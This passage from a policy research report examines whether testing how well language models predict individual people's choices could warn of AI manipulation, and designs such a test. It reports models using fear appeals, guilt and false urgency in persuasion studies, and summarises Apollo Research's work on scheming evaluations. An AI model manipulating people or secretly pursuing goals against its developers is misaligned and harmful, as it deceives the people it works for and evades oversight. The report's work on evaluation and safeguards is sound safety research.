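The results on health may be weak because safety training made the model duller on medical subjects, or because the cards were unusually persuasive. People in India also responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore can't test manipulation in one setting and assume that the result holds elsewhere.

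The study shows that the model could change what people believed and did, but it doesn't show that manipulation caused those changes. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts any change of mind, including one caused by a good argument. A conversation also differs from a set of cards in many ways besides the tactics used.

The researchers measured the tactics separately, using another language model to look for eight of them in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But the two versions changed minds on policy about equally well. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups.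 These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the model could tell which argument would work on which person. King's list of next steps covers deeply held personal beliefs, audio and video, and models that act as agents, but not predicting a particular person's choices.

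### OpenAI, Anthropic and governments

OpenAI originally included persuasion among the four risks it tracked most closely. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, when its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

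OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not explain how it assessed persuasion against each one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes what the company does instead, including writing rules for how its models behave, restricting their use in political campaigns and investigating misuse.

OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists manipulation as one of four major risks. It defines levels of ability for the other three but not for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The company believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI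 was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Manipulation comes up under misalignment, where a developer might offer evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users, which concerns their inclinations rather than their abilities. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a separate compliance framework under which the company does assess harmful manipulation.

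The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. It requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which it defines to include personalised targeting and attempts to influence powerful decision-makers. The British government's AI Security Institute worked on Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials, which measured changes in opinions and donations.

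None of these organisations has published a threshold for how well a model may predict a particular person's choices. The EU's definition comes closest, but a developer could assess personalised targeting without scoring any predictions, by comparing how persuasive a model is with and without personal data.

### Where the idea came from

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged caution about designing advanced AI systems around models of human behaviour or preferences. One reason they gave is that such models can make a system's work harder to check. For example, an editor's approval of an AI's articles is independent evidence that they are good if the AI knows nothing about her, but it is weaker evidence if the AI can predict which mistakes she will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant recommended more research on systems that work without such models, while accepting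 that this would be difficult.

Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list of dangerous capabilities includes "political strategy", which covers the social modelling a person or group would need to gain political influence. Their example is doing well in forecasting competitions about world affairs. Such competitions involve forecasting events that depend on many people, which differs from predicting what one official will decide. Shevlane and colleagues treat social modelling as part of a larger ability and do not propose a separate threshold for it.

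### The argument for a test

The case for testing individual-level prediction rests on three claims:

1. Forecasting how a person will respond contributes materially to manipulating that person.
2. Testers can measure this ability before the harm appears.
3. The result would change a decision.

If any of them is false, the test could still be interesting as research, but a developer would have little reason to run it before releasing a model.

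### How much forecasting adds to manipulation

Models persuade people well without forecasting their choices, which is an objection to the claim that forecasting helps manipulators. In the largest trial, personal information added only about 0.4 points to the effect on opinions. This shows that a manipulator doesn't need forecasts, but it doesn't show how much far more accurate forecasts would add.

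A simple calculation shows what that depends on. Suppose the newspaper has several emails that work equally well on the average reader, and sends Ines the one it expects to work best on her. If responses follow a bell curve, the extra gain over picking an email at random is:

extra gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of the emails on Ines, and s is the standard deviation of the actual effects, in percentage points. The value of m depends only on how many emails there are to choose from. It is 1.54 for ten emails and 2.51 for a hundred.

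| Quality of the forecast (r) | Variation between emails (s) | Extra gain from 10 emails | Extra gain from 100 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 points | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.8 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

If the trials found small benefits because the forecasts were poor, better forecasts could make tailored manipulation several times more effective. A language model could then add to the danger, since it can write a hundred messages as easily as ten. But if people respond to most messages in much the same way, even an excellent forecast would add almost nothing. A prediction test can at best measure r, so someone else would have to measure s.

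The test would also have to cover responses to messages. The argument is weaker for most existing tests because they cover plain choices instead.

Another objection is that advertisers and online platforms have predicted people's behaviour for years, so AI developers would be testing for something that already exists. This objection has some merit under OpenAI's "net new" criterion and Google's comparison with a world without generative AI. But few people outside a platform have its logs, whereas anyone with a language model can try to predict a person's choices from that person's emails. An abusive former partner or a small group of swindlers could gain this ability. The relevant measure is therefore how much a model improves on the tools such people already have.

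### Whether the warning would come in time

Researchers can already measure this ability by scoring forecasts about individuals. OpenAI's stricter criterion for measurability requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. Nobody has shown that prediction scores closely track the potential for severe harm from manipulation.

It is also too late to warn about AI persuasion in general. Manipulation that depends on detailed knowledge of the target may still lie ahead, but the test might not warn of that either. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, the advantage of a full record over demographics hardly grew. If that pattern continued while models became more manipulative for other reasons, the test would give no warning.

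Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a discouraging precedent. It looked back at tests meant to give early warning of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. The tests, which the company built in May 2024, measured two abilities it considered components of scheming: the model's ability to reason about itself, and theory of mind, which is the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one task, the model had to use a doctor's email to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the user learn the baby's sex early.

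Later that year, Apollo Research built tests that measured scheming directly, then compared 22 models' results on them with their results on the precursor tests. It tried many pairs of cut-offs, one for each kind of test, to find a precursor score that reliably flagged the models that later did well at scheming. Some pairs worked, but often only because the scheming cut-off was so high that almost no model reached it. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo Research judged the precursors clearly inadequate for high-stakes decisions.

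Part of the trouble was that the hard versions of the tasks often depended on a single unexpected insight, so even very capable models scored zero. A test with hundreds of forecasts should avoid that, because the score can improve gradually. Apollo Research also cautions that its scheming tests mixed what models could do with what they were inclined to do, which may have made the results harder to predict.

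A more serious concern is its finding that the precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the models' general ability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming scores. If scores for predicting individuals also followed general ability closely, a developer would learn little from them beyond what ordinary benchmarks already show. The gain from personal data might be a better measure than raw accuracy, because it excludes what the model can do without the person's record.

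A second precedent concerns manipulation itself. Akbulut and colleagues had thought that the frequency of manipulative tactics might be a convenient measure before release, but it did not reliably predict whether manipulation succeeded. Counting tactics seems at least as close to manipulation as forecasting survey answers is, so a forecasting test needs its own evidence that models with higher scores manipulate people more successfully.

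### Measuring manipulation directly

Apollo Research advises testers to measure the ability they care about wherever possible, and to build a precursor test only when it isn't. Google DeepMind has shown that testers can measure manipulation, at least on a small scale, which is a strong argument against relying on forecasts alone.

A forecasting test manipulates nobody, so it isn't limited to low stakes, such as part of a £3 bonus. It could cover more important decisions, such as whether someone left a job, as long as the person had already made them. Using that person's data still raises privacy problems. The test would show only whether the model predicted the decision, but it could do that for choices in which no researcher should interfere.

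A forecasting test would also be quick to repeat. A developer could run the same stored questions on every new version of a model, whereas a trial with thousands of people takes too long to repeat that often. OpenAI already does something similar for the risks it tracks. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and more expensive studies when it needs better evidence. A developer could use the results of a forecasting test to decide when to pay for another human trial.

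For this purpose, missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, which leads the developer to run an unnecessary trial. The test could miss a model that manipulates people without knowing much about them, and the developer might then skip a trial it needed. Developers would therefore still need to run human trials from time to time, regardless of the forecasts.

Simulated people are another possible substitute for human participants, but they may give misleading results. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. They suggest that simulated participants behave differently from real ones. Digital twins that predicted real people's responses more accurately might make better test subjects, but manipulators could also use them to rehearse manipulation.

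The most useful direct experiment would vary the personal data. All participants would talk to the same model, but it would have the participant's own record in some cases, a stranger's record in others, and no record in the rest. If having the participant's own record made no difference, even when it was long and detailed, developers would have little reason to track how well models predict individuals. If it made a large difference, they could check whether the models that predicted individuals best also gained the most from the record. One such trial would do more to settle whether a forecasting test is worthwhile than many more measurements of accuracy.

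### What a developer would do with the result

A test result can change a decision only if the developer has said in advance how it will respond. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, which meant it needed stronger safeguards for release. A high score for predicting individuals wouldn't trigger this requirement at OpenAI, because persuasion is outside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Such a score doesn't clearly fit any of Anthropic's four thresholds either. Google could use the score as part of an alert threshold, but hasn't announced any plan to do so.

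Developers would have several options short of withholding a model. They could run a human trial before release, or stop customers from uploading someone else's private messages and asking what would persuade that person. They could also look for accounts that build digital twins of many named people, which would suit OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release. A forecasting test would help by showing which kinds of record greatly improve a model's predictions, and so which uploads deserve the most attention.

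Monitoring alone might miss misuse of this ability. A request such as "How would my sister react to this message?" is usually innocent, and it may not look manipulative even when the user intends to manipulate her. The user could then send the final message without using the AI system.

The same ability makes assistants useful. If Ines's assistant knows that she regrets signing up for free trials, it can remind her to cancel one. A threshold set too low would flag every good assistant, and developers would start to ignore it. But other dangerous capabilities are useful too. OpenAI tracks biological skills even though they can speed up the search for cures, and it notes that reducing a risk doesn't generally require making the model less capable. A developer could let an assistant predict what its own user wants while restricting predictions about other people. This restriction wouldn't remove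 the danger, because a company could still configure the assistant to work against its user.

### A few officials and executives

A small average effect can understate the danger when one person's decision matters a great deal. Suppose a committee of nine is split four to four, and a manipulator raises the last member's chance of voting for a merger from 50% to 55%. The chance that the merger goes ahead also rises by five points, whereas in Ines's case a five-point rise would be worth 60 pence a month to the newspaper.

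A manipulator could take the time to build a detailed model of that committee member, test hundreds of messages on it and wait for the right moment. Many officials and executives have also left long public records of speeches, interviews and past decisions. Individual-level prediction is therefore most likely to matter for these people, and the EU's code is right to mention them separately.

Lobbyists, lawyers and intelligence services already study powerful officials by hand, because the stakes justify the cost. The labour involved has protected ordinary people from this kind of study, and AI removes that protection, though each forecast may add little. A forecast about an official could be worth a lot, but rich opponents could already pay for the work. A model would change the situation for officials if it predicted them better than experienced staff could, or if it gave the same insight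 to people who can't afford such staff.

A developer worried about models predicting the choices of officials and executives would need to know how the model's forecasts compare with those of a skilled person who had spent a week studying the same record. Comparing the model with the most common answer would not show this.

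## How to build the test

Suppose a developer recruits 400 adults who agree to share some of their personal data. Over the next ten weeks, each makes 50 decisions, and a model tries to predict all 20,000. Nobody has run this exact test, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### The threat scenario

The developer should start with the harm it is worried about, because the harm determines what data the model should receive and what it should predict. Here, a fraudster has broken into a stranger's email account. He pastes her emails and receipts into a language model and asks which offers she would accept and what he should say to her. The developer wants to know how much the model would help him.

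Tests for other threats need different records. The record should contain speeches and past votes if the target is an official, or months of the user's conversations with an assistant if the concern is that the assistant might work against that user.

### The person record

Each participant supplies a year of receipts and the emails they wrote in that time, and fills in a short form about their age, income, education and other demographic facts. The emails also raise privacy problems for the people who received them. A long interview might improve some predictions, but the fraudster would not have one.

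The developer closes the record on a fixed date, before the first decision. If a participant has written about one of the coming decisions, the developer removes that passage from the record.

### Fifty decisions

Everyone faces the same 50 decisions, each with two options, so that the developer can compare people.

| Kind of decision | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 10 | Take £5 today or £7 in a month |
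| Real money, with a message half the time | 20 | Keep a £3 bonus or put it in a savings pot that pays £4 in a month |
| Imaginary | 20 | Accept a better-paid job in another city |

The developer first tries the decisions on other people and drops any that nearly everyone makes the same way, since a participant's record would add little to predicting them. To measure how consistently participants choose, the developer asks them to make ten of the decisions again two weeks later.

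The test includes imaginary decisions to cover choices too large to stage, and real ones because a model may expect people to act on their opinions more than they do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared people in a climate experiment with simulations of them. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations.

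### What to compare the model with

A high score could have several dull explanations, and each comparison rules one out.

| Who makes the forecasts | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|
| The same model with no record | The model knows what most people choose |
| The same model with demographic facts | The model knows what people of that age and income choose |
| The same model with another participant's record | Any real person's record would have helped |
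| A simple statistical model trained on other participants | Ordinary software would do just as well |
| A close friend or partner | The choices are obvious to anyone who knows the person |

Swapping in another person's record matters even when there is already a test with no record, as *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) shows. In that study, 601 people did several psychological tasks, with bonuses for good performance. A fine-tuned model then received a record of someone's choices in one task and predicted their choices in another. Its penalty for each choice was −ln(p), where p is the probability it had given to what the person did, so lower numbers are better.

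| Type of task | Own record | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which options pay best | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Weighing risk, reward and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Learning patterns and categories | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

People's own records helped in every type of task, but a stranger's record also helped. It produced three quarters of the improvement in the pattern tasks and a tenth in the sharing tasks. Without the swap, a tester would have attributed all of the improvement to knowing the person. The swap may not be a perfect control, because Asano and colleagues had trained the model only on matching records, and a mismatched one could have worsened its predictions. In the 400-person test, the developer could make the comparison stricter by swapping in the record of someone of the same sex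 and a similar age and income.

The developer can measure how much data the statistical model needs to predict as well as the language model. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) calls this amount the language model's equivalent sample size. To find it, the developer trains the statistical model on data from 25 participants, then 50, then 100 and so on, until it matches the language model. In the paper's test on an American household survey, the statistical model needed data on about 20 people to match the language model at predicting hourly wages, and about 600 to match it at predicting who owned a home.

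We can use this number to judge how much the model would help the fraudster. He has no data on how hundreds of people responded to his new scam, so a model as useful as data from 300 people gives him something he could not easily get elsewhere. If it is only as useful as data from 20, he could learn as much from his first few attempts.

Each participant also names a friend or partner, and the developer pays that person for accurate forecasts of ten of the decisions. The friend should first see what share of people chose each option in the trial run. Otherwise the model could beat the friend just by having better information about people in general, as the Facebook model may have done when it beat spouses at predicting questionnaire scores. If friends do much better than the model, they probably know something that the record lacks.

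### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

The model gives a probability for each decision. Suppose Ines takes part, and the model gives a 70% chance that she will wait a month for the £7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, which counts as 1 if she waits and 0 if she does not:

- If she waits, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If she takes the £5 today, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

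Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. Simply measuring the distance between forecast and outcome does not have this property. If Ines's true chance of waiting is 70%, the expected scores are:

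| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score rewards a model for reporting its actual probabilities, while the distance measure rewards it for overstating its confidence. Accuracy treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike. If the model's confidence is justified, the 99% forecast is much more useful to the fraudster, because he can target only the people and offers about which the model is confident.

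### Across people and across questions

The developer should also report both the correlation across people, calculated separately for each decision, and the correlation across questions, because a fraudster could use the model in two ways. The correlation across people measures how well the model predicts who is most likely to accept a particular offer, which matters if he has one offer and many possible victims. The correlation across questions is closer to measuring how well it predicts which of many offers would suit a particular victim.

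A model can have a high correlation across questions without telling people apart, so the developer should always show this correlation next to the one the same model gets without the person's record.

### The most predictable tenth

An average over 400 people could hide a small group whom the model predicts very well, and a fraudster would look for those people. Selecting the 40 participants with the highest accuracy would not isolate this group, because it would also pick out people whose choices the model guessed by luck. If the model's true accuracy were 70% for everybody, and each person made 50 decisions, chance alone would give the top tenth an average measured accuracy of about 81%.

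To avoid this, the developer can use half of each person's decisions to choose the top tenth and the other half to score them. If everyone is equally predictable, the second score will fall back to about 70%.

Some people will be in the top tenth only because they are typical, so the developer should repeat the exercise, this time choosing people by how much personal data improves the predictions instead of by accuracy. Di Cursi and colleagues found that low average errors could come from guessing what people usually score, so results are also worth reporting separately for people who often make unusual choices.

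### Why 20,000 decisions count as 5,800

If the model predicts one of Ines's decisions correctly, it is slightly more likely to be right about her others, because some people are easier to predict. Fifty decisions by one person therefore carry less information than 50 decisions by 50 people. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, using a formula that *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives for medical studies:

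design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per person, and ρ is the correlation between the model's successes on decisions by the same person. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 20,000 decisions then count as 20,000 / 3.45, or about 5,800. If the model's accuracy is 70%, the 95% confidence interval is:

±1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5,800) ≈ ±1.2 points

Someone who ignored the problem would report ±0.6 points. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that the model's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

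Researchers often underestimate the standard error of a test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

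Recruiting more people narrows the interval more than asking each person for more decisions. Doubling the number of people from 400 to 800 would narrow it to ±0.8 points, while doubling the decisions from 50 to 100 each would narrow it only to ±1.1.

The interval also applies only to new people making the same 50 decisions, and the fraudster's offers will not be among them. If the model's accuracy varies across decisions with a standard deviation of 15 points, testing 50 decisions leaves an uncertainty of about ±4 points in its average accuracy on similar decisions. To reduce that uncertainty, the developer needs to test more decisions, perhaps by giving different participants different sets.

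The gain from personal data has its own interval. Miller recommends comparing two sets of answers question by question, because both tend to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones. Suppose accuracy with and without the record each has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the gain is then:

√(0.6² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6 points

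That makes the interval ±1.2 points. Testing the two versions on different groups of people would have widened it to ±1.7.

### Messages at random

The test so far measures how well the model predicts choices, but the fraudster also wants to change them. So in 20 of the decisions, a computer randomly decides whether a participant sees a message before choosing. For the savings pot, the message might be a reminder that the money will arrive in time for Christmas. The messages give honest reasons, so the results may not fully apply to manipulative messages.

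For each person and decision, the model forecasts the choice both with and without the message. The difference is the predicted uplift, which the developer can check only for groups. For each decision, it splits the participants into the half with the higher predicted uplift and the half with the lower, then compares people who saw the message with people who did not. The results might look like this:

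| | Saved, with message | Saved, without message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher predicted uplift | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Lower predicted uplift | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The message worked 8 points better on the people the model had picked. Splitting people separately for each decision matters because, if the developer put all the decisions into one list, the model could do well by identifying which messages work on everybody.

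This part of the test is much less precise than the rest. With 400 people and 20 decisions, the interval around the 8-point gap is about ±4.4 points, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 points. A developer who wants to detect smaller gaps will need several times as many people.

The simplest method is to split people into two halves. *Orthogonal Uplift Learning with Permutation-Invariant Representations for Combinatorial Treatments* (2026) instead ranks everyone by predicted uplift and measures how the total gain grows moving down the list. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) gives confidence intervals for a family of such measures.

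Li and Ji's results are a strong reason to include the messages, even though the test would be cheaper without them, rather than assume that a model that predicts choices well also predicts uplift well. They had three language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 interventions to encourage action on climate change. The language models' errors in predicting people's responses were only 7% larger than those of simple regression models trained on the human data, but their errors in predicting the interventions' average effects were more than twice as large. When Li and Ji then picked the style of prompt that best predicted individual responses, the predictions of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. Their study looked at average effects and used small, older models. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to check.

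### Keeping the answers out of the model

A test can't measure prediction if the model has already seen the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. One is that the record contains something from after the decision, such as an email in which Ines mentions what she did with her £7. Ending the record before the decision prevents this.

The answers may also have been in the model's training data. This is a particular risk with published surveys and famous experiments. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins show a default effect, the tendency to stick with an option that someone else has already selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. They had probably learned the classic experiment's published result.

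The risk that a model has already seen the answer is greater for public figures. A model asked to predict a senator's vote may have been trained on reports of that vote, and removing the senator's name may not help if the model can identify the senator from the speeches.

The best remedy is to use decisions that people make after the model's training ends. In the 400-person test, the developer can also store the model's forecasts before the participants choose. The developer should block web searches or restrict them to pages saved before the first decision.

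Later models are harder to test this way, because their training may finish after the ten weeks are over. The developer can reuse the old decisions if it keeps them off the internet and out of its training data, and it should add some new ones each year. If a new model does much better on the old decisions than on the new ones, and an older model does equally well on both, some of the answers have probably leaked.

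### Why elicitation should include fine-tuning

The fraudster could fine-tune an open-weight model on people's decisions, or pay for a fine-tuning service. If the developer tests only the ordinary chat version, it may greatly underestimate what he could do.

Testing a model only before fine-tuning could understate how well it can use personal data. In Asano and colleagues' tests, giving Qwen3-8B a person's own record before fine-tuning made its predictions worse than giving it no record in two of the four types of task. After fine-tuning, people's own records helped in all four. Chiron's results also suggest that fine-tuning matters, since it did better than much more famous general models after being fine-tuned on individuals' decisions.

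Fine-tuning on the 400 participants is another way answers can leak into the test. To prevent this, the developer divides them into five groups of 80, fine-tunes on four groups and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until it has predicted everyone's choices. It should also hold back some decisions, because the fraudster's offer will usually be new to the model, and Asano and colleagues found smaller improvements on tasks that were missing from the training data. The comparison without a record should also use a fine-tuned model. Otherwise the measured gain from personal data will include whatever fine-tuning taught the model about people in general.

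Simple changes to the record a model reads can also improve its predictions. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) raised accuracy by about 1.2 points just by rearranging people's survey answers under three headings: their background, how they make decisions, and how they evaluate options. A shorter record sometimes works better. When Li and colleagues varied how much of an interview a model read before predicting changes of view, the full interview was the single best length for only 2 of the 54 participants on each topic.

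The developer should choose among these methods using only the groups it is training on, so that it does not pick a method that scored best on the test by luck. It should choose a method for uplift separately, given what happened when Li and Ji selected prompts by how well they predicted responses. If safety training makes the model refuse to make predictions about a private person, the developer should test a version without that training, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

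No amount of effort proves that a model could not do better. Wang and colleagues say their results show how well the methods they tried worked, not the best any digital twin could achieve. The developer should therefore publish how much time and money it spent, and whether the score was still rising when the work stopped.

### Do higher scores go with better manipulation?

The developer needs a separate experiment to find out whether prediction scores give a useful warning. In this experiment, the same models try to change people's decisions, some with the person's record and some without.

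Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a minimum standard for using a harmless task to stand in for a harmful one. Results on the harmless task should explain more than a quarter of the variation (a correlation above 0.5) on similar tasks that were not used to fit the relationship.

With only a few models, the estimated correlation between prediction and manipulation will be very uncertain. If 12 models give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87. With 30 models, it runs from 0.31 to 0.79.

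General ability alone could also produce a correlation between prediction and manipulation. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

A developer could rule this out by fine-tuning two copies of a model to differ in one ability, using a person's record to predict their choices. The first copy would be trained on people's decisions paired with their own records. The second would be trained on the same decisions with the records shuffled, so that it learned about people in general but not how to use a record. Both copies would then try to influence new participants in a low-stakes experiment. If the first copy predicted individuals much better but was no better at influencing them, prediction would probably be a poor warning sign.

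Existing studies of persuasion could provide a quicker first check. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much conversations with different models change people's political opinions, so a developer could see whether the models rank in the same order on prediction. The rankings may differ, because opinions changed more than four times as much in conversations where the model urged people to act as in those where it used tailored messages. These results are correlations, however, and a model can change someone's opinion without manipulating them.

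### Setting a threshold

A developer should choose the threshold before it sees the results. It has several options, and each has a weakness.

| Threshold | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy | 80% of decisions | Easy decisions would push any model over it |
| Gain from personal data | 5 points more than with no record | Older software might achieve the same gain |
| Lead over existing methods | Better than both friends and the statistical model | Matching a friend could be dangerous if it costs a penny per person |
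| Link to manipulation | The score above which models manipulate better when they have a record | Nobody has the data to set it |

The last option is the best in principle. Until someone has the data for it, the gain from personal data is a reasonable choice, with a second threshold for predicted uplift. Fixed accuracy is the easiest to explain but the worst option, because it depends mostly on which decisions the developer picked.

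The threshold also affects how many people the test needs. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a test should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. With 400 people and a standard error of 0.6 points, a test has that chance only if the gain is about 2.2 points or more. Vaccaro and colleagues also want testers to correct leniently for multiple comparisons, because strict corrections can hide a real risk. Testers should then publish both the corrected and uncorrected results, they say.

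A high score would justify a trial with real participants to test whether the model can manipulate people, which the score alone would not show. It would also justify limiting uploads of other people's private messages in the meantime. If the model predicted choices well but failed the test with random messages, the case for expensive safeguards would be much weaker.

A low score is harder to use, because a small or careless test will also produce one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which the developer must show that the effect is smaller than a limit set beforehand. Suppose the limit is a gain of 3 points. If the measured gain is 1 point, give or take 1.2, the whole interval is below the limit. If the measured gain is 2 points with the same margin of error, the interval extends to 3.2, and the developer cannot rule out a gain that matters.

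Even a convincing low score applies only to the kinds of records and decisions tested. A low score on a test that used emails might justify postponing a trial of manipulation based on stolen emails, but not skipping all manipulation trials.

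## Privacy limits on building the test

The 400-person test uses a year of each participant's receipts and the emails they wrote in that time. Using the whole inbox would be more realistic, because that is what the fraudster has. But records closer to the fraudster's would hurt participants more if they leaked, and would include more information about other people.

Publishing the records would let outsiders check the developer's results, but they could also use the data to fine-tune a model to predict people's choices. Any public dataset that pairs people's records with their choices carries this risk. Ye and colleagues built Chiron largely by fine-tuning on existing records, and they have published the model, code and data for other teams to build on.

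### Profiling under EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to developers outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to "analyse or predict" their preferences, reliability or behaviour. Predicting a particular person's choices fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling if the developer has a legal basis for it, and with recruited participants the obvious one is consent.

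Consent has to be specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If Ines withdraws in week six, the developer has to stop using her emails and will normally have to delete them. That may not be enough if the developer has already fine-tuned a model on them. The European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer should keep its fine-tuned copies separate from its main model so that it can delete them too.

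The rules are stricter for data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other characteristics. Processing such data is illegal unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of an official's partner can fall into this category, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2023, in a case about Facebook, it held that the ban covers a whole dataset containing even one sensitive item if the items cannot be separated when they are collected. It also held that the ban can apply to an inference even if the inference is wrong and the company was not trying to obtain it.

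A year of emails will almost certainly contain something sensitive, and a model may infer other sensitive facts that the emails don't state. In one task in Chiron's training data, the model has to identify a person's mental-health condition from their tweets. The developer should get participants' explicit consent for the whole record and warn them about what a model might infer from it.

### Does testing a model count as research?

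An AI company might prefer to use conversations it already holds instead of recruiting participants. The GDPR makes this easier for scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and refuse to delete it if deletion would seriously damage the research. They must have safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. To use sensitive data without consent, they also need permission in EU or national law. German law, for example, allows this use when the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the person the data is about.

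The GDPR's binding articles don't define scientific research, but its introduction supports a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work. There is therefore a good case for treating a safety study with published methods as research, and a weaker case for a routine check before each release.

The European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes the proposal and the dispute over it. Research would have to "contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways", aim to benefit society and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could have a commercial purpose. Some members of the European Parliament want the text to confirm that testing AI systems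 can qualify. Others want to exclude developing, training or optimising AI, and one of the two lead negotiators would limit the definition to independent work in the public interest.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem more open to research by companies. Under a Council draft from early 2026, whether work counts as research would depend partly on whether its approach is systematic, and research could take place in industry. Science Europe, in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in late November, also asks for a definition based on methods instead of expected uses. Under that approach, a developer that fixed its threshold in advance and published its failures would have a stronger case that its work is research than one that kept everything internal.

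None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they can't start negotiating with the Parliament until it agrees its own. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That definition would have made it easier to argue that coded records are not personal data for someone who can't identify the people in them. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), instead adds rules for coded data, including for when an organisation passes it to someone who could identify the people in it. Those rules would affect any developer that wanted outsiders to check its test. Until the law changes, the developer should assume that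 coded records are still personal data, at least while it holds the key.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts research as scientific if it can reasonably be described that way, whether or not it is commercial.

### The AI Act and France's judges

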